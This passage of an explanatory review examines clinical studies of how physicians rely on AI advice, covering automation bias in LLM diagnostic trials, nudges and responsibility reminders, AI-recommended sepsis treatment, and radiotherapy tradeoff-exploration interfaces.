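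Unless researchers know how often physicians make the same error without seeing the AI's suggestion, they can mistake a shared error for one that the AI caused. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an AI suggested diagnoses while physicians interviewed simulated patients. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the matches among physicians who saw the wrong suggestion would probably have happened anyway, because the same patients misled both the physicians and the AI.

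### Whether it matters that a machine gave the advice

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute that Qazi's trial demonstrated automation bias. Any wrong information might have lowered the physicians' scores, whether it came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Showing that the chatbot made a difference would require a comparison group that received the same errors from another source.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, an October 2026 article on BioEngineer.org, describes a study that randomly assigned doctors who teach internal medicine to believe that a consultation came from either an AI or a human specialist. The doctors rated the advice about equally highly in both cases and adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates.

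This supports the objection, because it suggests that doctors respond to the content of advice rather than to whether they think a machine wrote it. It is not a full test, since wrong advice might still be more persuasive under one label than the other. In the chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, which comes closer to a full test, wrong advice also lowered accuracy, by a similar amount whether doctors thought it came from an AI or a radiologist. Goddard's review also supports the objection, since its highest reversal rate was among physicians using ordinary electronic resources.

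Lay people may care more about the source of advice. In the survey experiment *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, how credible participants found advice depended slightly on whether it was attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT.

The objection to the name "automation bias" is probably right. Qazi's trial is good evidence of overreliance but weaker evidence of automation bias, because a physician could have weighed the ALS suggestion carefully and still found it persuasive.

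But even if the objection is right, the errors are just as dangerous to patients. A chatbot can also give a specific, confident recommendation for every patient a doctor sees, which a textbook or a busy colleague cannot. Doctors who trust all sources equally may still follow far more wrong advice from the one they consult most often.

### Warning doctors about particular answers

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) went on to test a countermeasure in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The design was similar, with 72 AI-trained physicians, six vignettes and planted errors in three recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The other half saw two additional cues:

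- a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give them a realistic idea of how often it is right;
- a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be small or substantial, and the trial cannot show which cue produced it. The coloured light seems more promising because the other cue, a general accuracy figure, is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, so it cannot help a doctor tell which it is.

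The light depends on the other models detecting the error. If each of three models misses 20% of errors independently, all three will miss fewer than 1% of them. If they tend to miss the same errors, all three could miss almost 20%, and the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong recommendation. Planted errors may make the method look better than it is, because other models can often detect a change that researchers made to a sound recommendation but may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

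The light is also advice. Physicians may have examined recommendations with red lights more closely, or they may have rejected them without checking. Either response would raise scores in this trial, but only closer examination would protect a patient when the light is wrong.

### Reminding doctors who is responsible

Another approach is to tell doctors who will be held responsible for a mistake. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 96 Chinese physicians to four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from national licensing exam questions, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnoses and could revise their own where they disagreed.

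One group received no special statement about responsibility. A second read that physicians were fully responsible for the outcome, and a third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The fourth saw a reminder about accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
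|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no difference, which casts doubt on the idea that legal liability alone will make doctors check an AI's work. The reminder at the moment of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

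How it did so is unclear. Physicians who shared responsibility changed their diagnoses about as often as those who saw the reminder, but finished 22 points lower. The reminder may have made physicians think harder about which changes to make. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less careful, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. Each group had only 24 physicians, so differences in ability between the groups may also have contributed.

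The small gap between confidence and accuracy is weak evidence that physicians could tell which of their diagnoses were wrong. The values are so small that they are probably differences between each physician's average confidence and average accuracy. On that measure, a physician who felt 70% sure of every diagnosis and got 70% of them right would have a gap of zero.

A reminder may also become less effective with repeated use. These physicians saw it across ten cases in one sitting, but a doctor who disagreed with an AI several times a day might soon click past it.

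### Making the doctor decide first

All the physicians in Liu and Wu's trial had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so the trial cannot show whether this requirement helped. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such a requirement outside medicine in *To Trust or to Think*, where 199 lay participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to reveal it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing an explanation, but participants liked the most effective ones least.

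In Fogliato's study, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted less wrong advice, but also less right advice. Whether deciding first is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. For example, suppose a clinician working alone is right about 60% of patients and makes errors that are independent of the AI's. Suppose also that, where the two would disagree, deciding first makes the clinician accept right advice 10 percentage points less often and wrong advice 15 points less often. For every 100 patients, this would have the following effects.

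| AI's accuracy | Corrections lost | Mistakes avoided | Net effect of deciding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 more patients right |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 fewer patients right |
| 95% | 3.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 fewer patients right |

Deciding on a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation protects clinicians from a mediocre AI's errors, but it also means they benefit less from a very good AI's advice. The calculation counts all mistakes as equally harmful, whereas a hospital might accept three errors that the AI would have corrected in order to avoid one fatal dose. Deciding first may also keep clinicians in practice and leave a record of what they would have done alone.

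### What stronger models change

The two Goh trials and Everett's trial used GPT-4, Qazi's used GPT-4o and then ChatGPT-5.1, and Liu and Wu used GPT-5.2. Stronger models have since replaced all of these. OpenAI's o3, also now an older model, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. Twenty internal medicine physicians ranked it first in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed.

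Better models give wrong advice less often, so the trials with GPT-4 probably understate how much doctors could gain from current advice. Doctors also lose more by ignoring better advice, and this may already have happened in Liu and Wu's trial. GPT-5.2 would probably answer most licensing-exam questions correctly, yet physicians in the group with no statement got only 59% of their final diagnoses right. If the model's advice was mostly correct, they rejected a lot of good advice, and a more accurate model would not have helped them much.

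The errors a stronger model still makes are no easier to catch, and may be harder. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared the answers o3 gave with and without tools such as guideline searches and clinical calculators. One case was a woman with a racing heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard drug. With tools, it found a guideline warning that adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways of people with asthma, and recommended verapamil instead.

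The physicians found the reasoning with tools more trustworthy in 103 of 115 treatment cases. They also sometimes ranked a wrong answer from the tool-using model above the alternatives. This is weak evidence of overreliance, since they had to rank one answer first even if all were wrong. But a wrong recommendation that cites a real guideline will probably be more persuasive than one that cites a test the patient never had.

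A stronger model also cannot supply facts about the patient that nobody has given it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues give the example of a two-centimetre lump that doctors find by chance in a hospital patient's lung. An immediate biopsy might suit someone who is unlikely to return, while a scan might suit someone who is reluctant to have an invasive procedure. For a patient who does not have long to live, periodic imaging might be best. A better model may estimate the risk of cancer more accurately, but the doctor still has to find out which of these circumstances apply to the patient.

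## Studies of sepsis treatment advice in intensive care

Researchers can use sepsis to study advice about treatment itself, because intensive-care doctors adjust the treatment every few hours, usually have several reasonable options, and often disagree about which is best.

### The choice between fluid and blood-pressure drugs

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs don't get enough blood. Doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluid or with vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Later, doctors may give diuretics, which remove the extra fluid through the urine.

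Sepsis guidelines recommend starting with about 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight and adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. They cover the following hours and days in much less detail. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, use the case of an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia whose blood pressure has dropped to 84/45. She is already breathing pure oxygen through a mask, and more fluid in her lungs could put her on a ventilator. She also has a new irregular heartbeat, which a vasopressor could make worse. The doctors who treated her gave her a diuretic and no vasopressor.

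### How past records become a recommendation

The best-known system for this decision is the AI Clinician, which researchers introduced in 2018. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt it using the records of 18,143 patients from an American hospital. It works as follows:

1. The software divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks.
2. It sorts the blocks into 750 groups, or states, with similar vital signs and test results.
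3. It sorts the treatments into 25 options, combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.
4. For each state, it estimates which option gives the best chance of survival, allowing for the treatments that come later.
5. For a new patient, it finds the matching state and recommends the option with the highest estimate.

A newer, simpler model from the same research group finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and divides them among 12 treatments. Each treatment combines one of four choices about fluid (including diuretics) with one of three about vasopressors. The model then recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

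| Treatment for the next four hours | Similar patients | Died in hospital | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 litre of fluid, no vasopressor | 45 | 9 | 20% |
| Up to 1 litre of fluid, one vasopressor | 35 | 14 | 40% |
| No fluid, one vasopressor | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| No fluid, no vasopressor | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The model would recommend giving neither fluid nor a vasopressor. But perhaps doctors gave those ten patients neither treatment because the patients were visibly recovering, while the 35 who received both were already sicker. The model can match patients only on what the record contains. The numbers are also small, so one more death among those ten would double their estimated risk.

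Something similar may have happened with the real model. It rated giving neither treatment as the best choice for two patients with low blood pressure, and many of the doctors in the reasoning-cues study disagreed.

Other AI systems address only part of the decision. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describes some that predict how much fluid a patient will need and others that estimate whether fluid will help.

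### Why past records cannot show whether the advice is good

Nobody can observe how a past patient would have fared on a different treatment. Researchers therefore use weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the model would have recommended. For each block of a patient's stay, they divide the probability that the model would choose the treatment the patient received by the probability that the doctors would, and then multiply these ratios together.

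One problem with reweighting is that few patients get treatment that matches the model's for long. Doctors' treatment matches the newer model's in roughly 60% of blocks. If each match were independent of the last, only about six patients in 1,000 would match for ten blocks in a row, so a few patients can dominate the result. Reweighting also doesn't correct for doctors responding to things the record leaves out.

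*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 6,928 patients whose data had not been used to train the newer model. Survival scored 15 points and death −15, with small adjustments for changes in the severity of illness. Overall, the model's choices scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

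The model seems least reliable in complex cases, where doctors most want help. It scored 1.43 points below the doctors when widely differing treatments seemed plausible, and 2.98 below them when patients had abnormal results in many organ systems. Either deficit could be due to chance, but in both groups the model did significantly worse relative to the doctors than it did with other patients. Severity alone did not have this effect. Among the sickest patients, the model scored an estimated 2.37 points above the doctors.

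### Clinicians who negotiated with the advice

In the 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from the records. The clinicians decided the first case alone and received the AI Clinician's advice on the other three. For fluids and for vasopressors, they chose whether to start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

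Clinicians made the same choice as the AI in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they did not. The transcripts showed that many clinicians had used part of the advice, so this small difference may understate its effect.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others |
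| Consider | 3 | Accepted all of it in some cases and none of it in others |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

One clinician who negotiated did not object to the norepinephrine the AI recommended, but wanted to try fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if necessary. Another was going to start a vasopressor as advised, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some as well. Others accepted the type of treatment but not the dose. One compared a recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

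These patterns may not be lasting habits, since each clinician received advice on only three patients. Even those who negotiated made half of their decisions with no apparent influence from the AI. Seniority did not explain the patterns, and both clinicians in the "trust" group were senior physicians.

Clinicians often had good reasons to hesitate. Eleven wanted bedside information that the AI did not have, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised. Raising the legs briefly sends more blood back to the heart and shows whether fluid is likely to help. But some clinicians rejected advice because it differed from normal practice. One said, "We never jump straight to vasopressors," although there is some evidence that giving them early could help. The study could not show whether negotiating led to better treatment, because nobody knew which treatment was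 best.

Clinicians rated the advice as more useful when it came with an explanation, but they did not follow it more often. In one format, the screen listed the measurements that had most influenced how the AI classified the patient. Clinicians rated this format 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale than the recommendation alone. But every clinician saw the formats in the same order, so the rating may have risen simply because they were getting used to the system.

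### How advice shifts doses

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how much advice changed the doses doctors prescribed. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour in a series of written cases. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw either the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation.

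| Information added | Average difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

Each figure is the average absolute difference from the doses that doctors prescribed for the same patients without added information. Because this measure ignores whether doses were higher or lower, ordinary variation between doctors would produce some difference even if the information had no effect. The differences were statistically significant when the added information was the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, but not when it was other doctors' doses.

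This doesn't prove that doctors find an AI more persuasive than their peers. The peer information showed the spread of actual past doses, whereas the AI proposed one specific dose, and the amounts often differed. A fair comparison would present the same dose under both labels, as Gaube and colleagues did with advice on chest X-rays.

The explanation made no clear difference, as in the antidepressant experiment. It listed the five measurements on which the patient most resembled others in the same state, and several doctors commented that these made little physiological sense. Doctors who rated the explanations useful prescribed no closer to the AI's doses than other doctors did.

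Doctors' years of practice had no relationship with how closely they followed the AI's advice on fluid, and explained less than 1% of the variation in how closely they followed its advice on vasopressors.

In this experiment, doctors' doses became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than they would normally give, but more varied when it was higher, possibly because some doctors accept a large increase while others refuse it. This matters for hospitals that hope decision support will make treatment more consistent.

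### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The same team then moved from written cases to a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each treated six patients there. They prescribed doses, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and could then change their doses. Four recommendations were safe and two were dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

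The researchers also asked whether the physicians would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice also includes cases where physicians did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague would probably have caught the error, if one was available. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion much more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%).

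Physicians who would stop unsafe advice could still be influenced by it. After unsafe recommendations, vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. The unsafe doses were much further from what physicians had planned, so giving the advice even a little weight could change the dose a lot. Physicians did not give significantly different weight to safe and unsafe recommendations. Festor and colleagues found that the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help, which would offer some protection.

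*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports results for the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking glasses worked. They looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. The physicians did not look significantly more at the four explanations beside it, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to work out what was wrong.

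This is weak evidence against explanations. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference in attention. More importantly, each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them more carefully would not necessarily have exposed the error. The result suggests that physicians recognised extreme doses from their own knowledge, but that knowledge would help less with subtle mistakes.

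### Information that prompts a second thought

If clinicians often use only part of a recommendation, other information might help them as much as a complete plan. In the reasoning-cues study (February 2026), Sivaraman and colleagues tested eight kinds of "reasoning cue", which they define as any single piece of information from an AI that could affect a decision. The cues included a risk score, an unusual feature of the case, how often other doctors had chosen a treatment, and a recommended plan.

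The researchers observed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud about four complex cases, three of which included an AI display. The transcripts showed 11 ways cues affected the doctors' thinking.

An AI display could prompt doctors to consider a treatment just by mentioning it. For a 71-year-old man whose lungs were getting worse after large amounts of fluid, 12 of the 19 doctors who saw an AI display considered a diuretic, and nine of them gave one. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered it. Doctors also reconsidered a plan when they saw that few others had chosen it. One doctor who had planned to give a diuretic said, "Pretty much nobody did that," and then looked for other ways to deal with the excess fluid.

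A cue could also lead doctors to do the opposite of what it suggested. One display flagged a patient's history of heart valve disease, which is normally a reason to give less fluid. Four of the five doctors who saw it checked further, found that a recent heart scan was normal, and decided she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. Counting how often doctors followed the cue would miss this effect.

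The study also describes adaptation, in which doctors altered a recommended plan to suit their own approach. When the AI recommended a second vasopressor for the same woman, some doctors decided to give fluid first and add the drug only if she did not respond.

Doctors were most interested in help with decisions that vary between clinicians, such as how much fluid to give, and least interested where they already had a protocol to follow. Only five or six doctors saw each combination of display and case. The researchers also did not score the treatments, so they could not tell whether cues that prompted more thought led to better or worse choices.

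### One recommendation or several options

The experiment that Sivaraman and colleagues published in October 2026 did score the treatments. It involved 228 American critical-care physicians, 92% of whom had at least five years' experience in intensive care. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats:

- a recommended treatment, which was the one with the lowest estimated risk of death;
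- options to consider, which were two or three treatments with low estimated risks, always including the recommended one;
- options to avoid, which were the one to three treatments with the highest estimated risks.

The researchers expected the two less prescriptive formats to leave physicians more room for their own judgement. Goddard's review had also suggested that giving information instead of a command reduces automation bias.

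The experiment used six complex cases from real records, including the 87-year-old woman with pneumonia. Each physician reviewed at least four cases, one of them without advice, and for each case chose one of 14 to 16 treatment options for the next four hours. Some options were conditional plans, such as giving fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. The model could not recommend these plans because they were not on its grid.

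Five specialists with 15 to 22 years of intensive-care experience had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had, or tied for, the highest rating for that patient.

| Format | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
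| No advice | 47.1% | n/a |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid. None of the three formats (a single recommendation, options to consider, or options to avoid) differed significantly from unaided decisions. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference, with a gain of nine percentage points (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). Results with a single recommendation and with options to consider did not differ significantly either (p = 0.14).

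The researchers originally planned to analyse the full seven-point ratings instead of the share of optimal choices. In that analysis, the single recommendation's advantage over the options to avoid was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and its advantage over unaided decisions looked smaller.

Physicians with a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it, but ignoring it would have produced a similar difference, since unaided physicians also did much better than the AI. Only the uncertain nine-point gain suggests that the poor advice helped.

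### Moving to a neighbouring treatment

To explain how poor advice might help, the researchers looked at where each choice lay on the treatment grid. They called a treatment adjacent if it was one step from a treatment the AI had mentioned, such as the same fluid with one vasopressor instead of none.

Physicians shown a single AI recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose it in 8.0%. This increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, but physicians' use of adjacent treatments did depend on the quality of the advice.

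| Quality of the recommendation | Adjacent choices, unaided | Adjacent choices, with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

When the advice was poor, adjacent treatments were optimal much more often than those further away. For a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53, the share of physicians choosing a conditional vasopressor plan rose by 24 percentage points as they moved towards the AI's recommendation, although the AI could not have proposed that plan.

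Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians selectively adapted weak advice, but the pattern in the table could appear even if physicians could not tell good advice from poor. A simpler explanation is that they moved part of the way towards any recommendation. Suppose every physician moves one step towards the AI. Those who start one step away end up on the recommended treatment, and those who start two steps away end up one step from it. When the advice was good, nearly half of unaided choices were already one step away, so this movement would leave fewer there. When it was poor, most were further away, so the same movement would leave more there.

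On this explanation, poor advice helped because the best treatment often happened to be next to the one the AI recommended. Moving part of the way towards a model's advice could often be useful if its wrong recommendations are usually close to the best treatment, but the same habit would do harm if the model recommends more fluid for a patient who needs less.

### Why a plain recommendation might do better than a list

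The researchers suggest that physicians can understand a single recommendation quickly, so those who disagree with it can focus on reassessing the patient. Interpreting a list of conflicting options takes effort and draws their attention away from the patient.

Some of the physicians' comments fit this account. Seven said that the AI had made them think harder about the case, and five of those had received a single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Six complained that the alternatives were confusing or contradictory, and five of those physicians were in the group shown options to consider. In the group shown options to avoid, 23 physicians said they would rather know what to do than what not to do.

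This evidence is limited, since only a few of the 158 physicians who wrote comments mentioned thinking harder. Physicians given a single recommendation also more often reported on a questionnaire that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. But in the earlier sepsis studies, what doctors said about an AI's usefulness was a poor guide to how they used it.

Physicians' choices are stronger evidence that lists do not protect judgement. When the options to consider were poor, physicians chose one of them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% for unaided physicians. When the options to avoid wrongly included a good treatment, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. When the list of options to avoid was correct, it hardly changed physicians' choices, because few would have chosen those treatments anyway.

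The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that making advice less prescriptive is enough to make it safer. It does not show that a single recommendation is generally better than a list, because the formats differed in content as well as layout, and a list could be good for a patient for whom the single recommendation was poor. A short list also differs from a tradeoff exploration interface, where the clinician can move continuously among plans.

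### What the panel and the six cases leave uncertain

The specialists' ratings are a reasonable standard, but the specialists often disagreed. They had to discuss 28 of the 88 ratings because their individual scores were more than three points apart. In at least one case, even the best treatment scored only 5 out of 7. For every patient, the panel thought at least three treatments were at least somewhat likely to help, so a choice that was not optimal could still be good. The results were similar when the researchers also counted treatments rated 6 or higher as successes.

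Ratings cannot show whether patients would have survived. If the model had found a better treatment that specialists do not yet recognise, the panel would have marked it as a mistake. The model's poor results in complex cases make it less likely that it found such a treatment, but those results come from records with their own problems.

The small number of cases is a more serious limitation. Each case had only one recommended treatment, and always following it would have scored 31.8%, which implies that the recommendation was optimal in about two of the six cases. The study therefore compares good advice for roughly two patients with poor advice for the other four. Recruiting more physicians would give a more precise estimate for these patients, but would not show whether the result holds for other patients.

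The researchers chose difficult cases because they expected advice to make little difference in simple ones. Most sepsis cases are simpler, and the model's advice for them is probably better. As with other accurate systems, physicians might then check the advice less closely and be less prepared for a complex case.

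## Interfaces that let clinicians explore tradeoffs

Tradeoff exploration interfaces let clinicians move continuously among options, unlike the short lists in the sepsis experiment. They are most developed in radiotherapy, where some hospitals were using commercial versions by 2017.

### Dose to the tumour and dose to healthy organs

Radiation kills cancer cells but also injures healthy tissue in its path. The prostate lies between the bladder and the rectum, so any plan that gives the whole prostate a full dose also irradiates part of both. In head and neck cancer, the target often lies close to the parotid glands, which make saliva. Too much radiation to these glands can leave a patient with a dry mouth for years.

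The physician usually writes down the dose the target should receive and the limits for each organ, and a specialist planner then looks for a plan that meets them. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* that these goals may conflict in ways nobody foresaw, so the planner has to make compromises. The physician often first sees the doses when approving the finished plan. Many physicians approve any plan that meets the limits, even though they might have chosen a different balance between the goals.

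### How weights pick a plan

Suppose a planner has three plans for a man with prostate cancer. Doses are in grays (Gy), the standard unit.

| Plan | Share of the target that gets too little dose | Average dose to the rectum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30 Gy |
| B | 5% | 24 Gy |
| C | 6% | 27 Gy |

Plan B dominates plan C because it is better on both goals, so nobody who cares only about these goals should choose C. Plans A and B are Pareto-optimal within this set because switching from either to any other plan makes at least one goal worse.

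Planning software traditionally combines the goals into one score, using a weight for each. Here the score could be the rectal dose plus w times the percentage of the target that gets too little radiation, with lower scores better. If w is 1, plan A scores 32, B scores 29 and C scores 33, so the software picks B. If w is 3, the scores are 36, 39 and 45, so it picks A. The choice switches from B to A when w is 2, and the software doesn't pick C at any weight.

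Few physicians could say in advance whether the weight w should be 1 or 3. *Trading robustness* (Cristoforetti, Süss and colleagues, 2026) describes the tedious routine that results, in which the planner guesses weights, waits for a plan, and tries again. Another method ranks the goals and satisfies them in order, but someone still has to choose the ranking before seeing what is possible. An exploration interface computes many plans first, then lets the clinician choose among them.

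### From a starting plan to a deliverable one

The details vary between systems, but the usual steps are:

1. **Starting plan.** The planner chooses the beam directions and the goals. In some systems the planner also makes a complete plan, and the software looks for alternatives around it.
2. **Set of optimal plans.** The software repeats the optimisation with different weights. It needs at least one more plan than there are goals, and the system that Müller and colleagues used computed about four per goal.
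3. **Interpolation.** The software blends the computed plans, so the clinician can see the options between them without waiting for a new calculation.
4. **Sliders.** Each slider controls one goal. Improving the rectal dose might worsen the dose to the target, and the display updates immediately. Some systems let the user lock a goal so that it cannot get worse than a chosen level.
5. **Deliverable plan.** The software turns the chosen dose pattern into instructions for the treatment machine and recalculates the dose, which can differ slightly from what the clinician saw on screen.

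Interpolation can produce plans that no choice of weights would. An equal blend of plans A and B gives the rectum an average of 27 Gy. The underdosed share of the target need not be halfway between theirs, because it depends on which spots each plan underdoses. If it is 4%, the blend scores 4w + 27. At every weight, at least one of A and B scores lower than that, so the software would never pick the blend. But neither plan dominates it, and a physician might well prefer it.

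### Physicians at the sliders

Müller and colleagues asked physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital to plan treatment for 22 of their former patients, 12 with brain tumours and 10 whose prostate had been removed. The physicians could not see the plan each patient had actually received. They used about nine sliders for a prostate case and 15 for a brain case.

The physicians chose a different balance from the planners. In the prostate cases, their plans gave a high dose to less of the rectum and bladder, but also gave the full dose to less of the target. In the brain cases, they accepted a higher maximum dose to the brainstem and tended to give the tumour a higher dose. In one case, the physician prioritised treating the tumour over a strict dose limit for the brainstem that planners usually respect.

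Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. A second physician, who had not done any of the planning, also compared the prostate plans.

| Preferred plan | Brain, planning physician | Prostate, planning physician | Prostate, second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Planner's | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| No preference | 3 | 2 | 2 |

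The planning physicians therefore preferred their own plan for only 5 of the 22 patients and the planner's for 12. In the brainstem case, the physician had no preference and wanted a plan halfway between the two. These differences were not statistically significant, and the physicians considered every plan acceptable. Müller and colleagues suggest that experienced planners already knew what the physicians wanted. The physicians also had little training with the sliders.

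The planners had made their plans with similar slider software, so the study mainly tested who should control the tradeoff. It does not show whether exploring tradeoffs leads to better plans. The disagreement between the two prostate physicians also shows how unstable a preference can be when both plans are reasonable.

Physicians took an average of 10 minutes to explore a prostate case and 16 minutes to explore a brain case, falling to 7 and 15 minutes with practice. Müller and colleagues estimated that the usual process took 7 minutes of a physician's time for a prostate case and 20 to 25 for a brain case, so physicians saved time only on brain cases. Planners saved more time, including about 45 minutes of adjusting and revising for each brain case. The figures for the usual process came partly from staff interviews, so the savings are approximate.

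### Exploration added to automated planning

By 2018, software could also propose a plan by learning from earlier patients' plans. Miguel-Chumacero, Currie and colleagues tested whether exploring tradeoffs could improve these proposals (*Effectiveness of Multi-Criteria Optimization-based Trade-Off exploration in combination with RapidPlan*, 2018). They made five new plans for each of 20 people with head and neck cancer and compared them with the plan the patient had received. One version of the software had learned from 54 ordinary plans, and the other from the same 54 plans after planners had improved them by exploring tradeoffs.

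| Plan | Average dose to left parotid | Average dose to right parotid | Plans that missed at least one limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.9 Gy | 24.8 Gy | 13 of 20 |
| Original, then explored | 16.7 Gy | 19.1 Gy | 2 of 20 |
| Automated, from ordinary plans | 22.3 Gy | 24.2 Gy | 13 of 20 |
| Automated, from ordinary plans, then explored | 16.7 Gy | 18.4 Gy | 3 of 20 |
| Automated, from explored plans | 16.8 Gy | 19.0 Gy | 7 of 20 |
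| Automated, from explored plans, then explored | 15.0 Gy | 17.1 Gy | 2 of 20 |

Exploring tradeoffs lowered the parotid doses by about 6 Gy, whether it began with the original plan or with the automated plan based on ordinary plans. But software trained on explored plans achieved nearly the same parotid doses before anyone moved a slider. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from consistently choosing to protect these glands, which software can copy.

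The planners followed a standard rule rather than weighing each patient's case separately. They kept reducing the parotid dose until the target dose was about to fall below its minimum. In one patient with an unusually large tumour, the target dose ended up slightly below the minimum. Replanning fixed this but added 2.4 Gy to the left parotid.

Miguel-Chumacero and colleagues report that the combined method always took less than 80 minutes, compared with an estimated 50 to 300 minutes for ordinary planning at their hospital. They did not ask which plans physicians preferred.

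### One balance for a whole hospital

Sliders can also set the policy for an automated planner instead of the plan for one patient. Wheeler, West and colleagues (2024) tested this approach for prostate cancer at two hospitals in *Multi-institutional evaluation of a Pareto navigation guided automated radiotherapy planning solution*. For each hospital, the developers consulted staff and used sliders with 10 past patients to find a suitable balance. The software then applied that balance to 20 other patients at that hospital.

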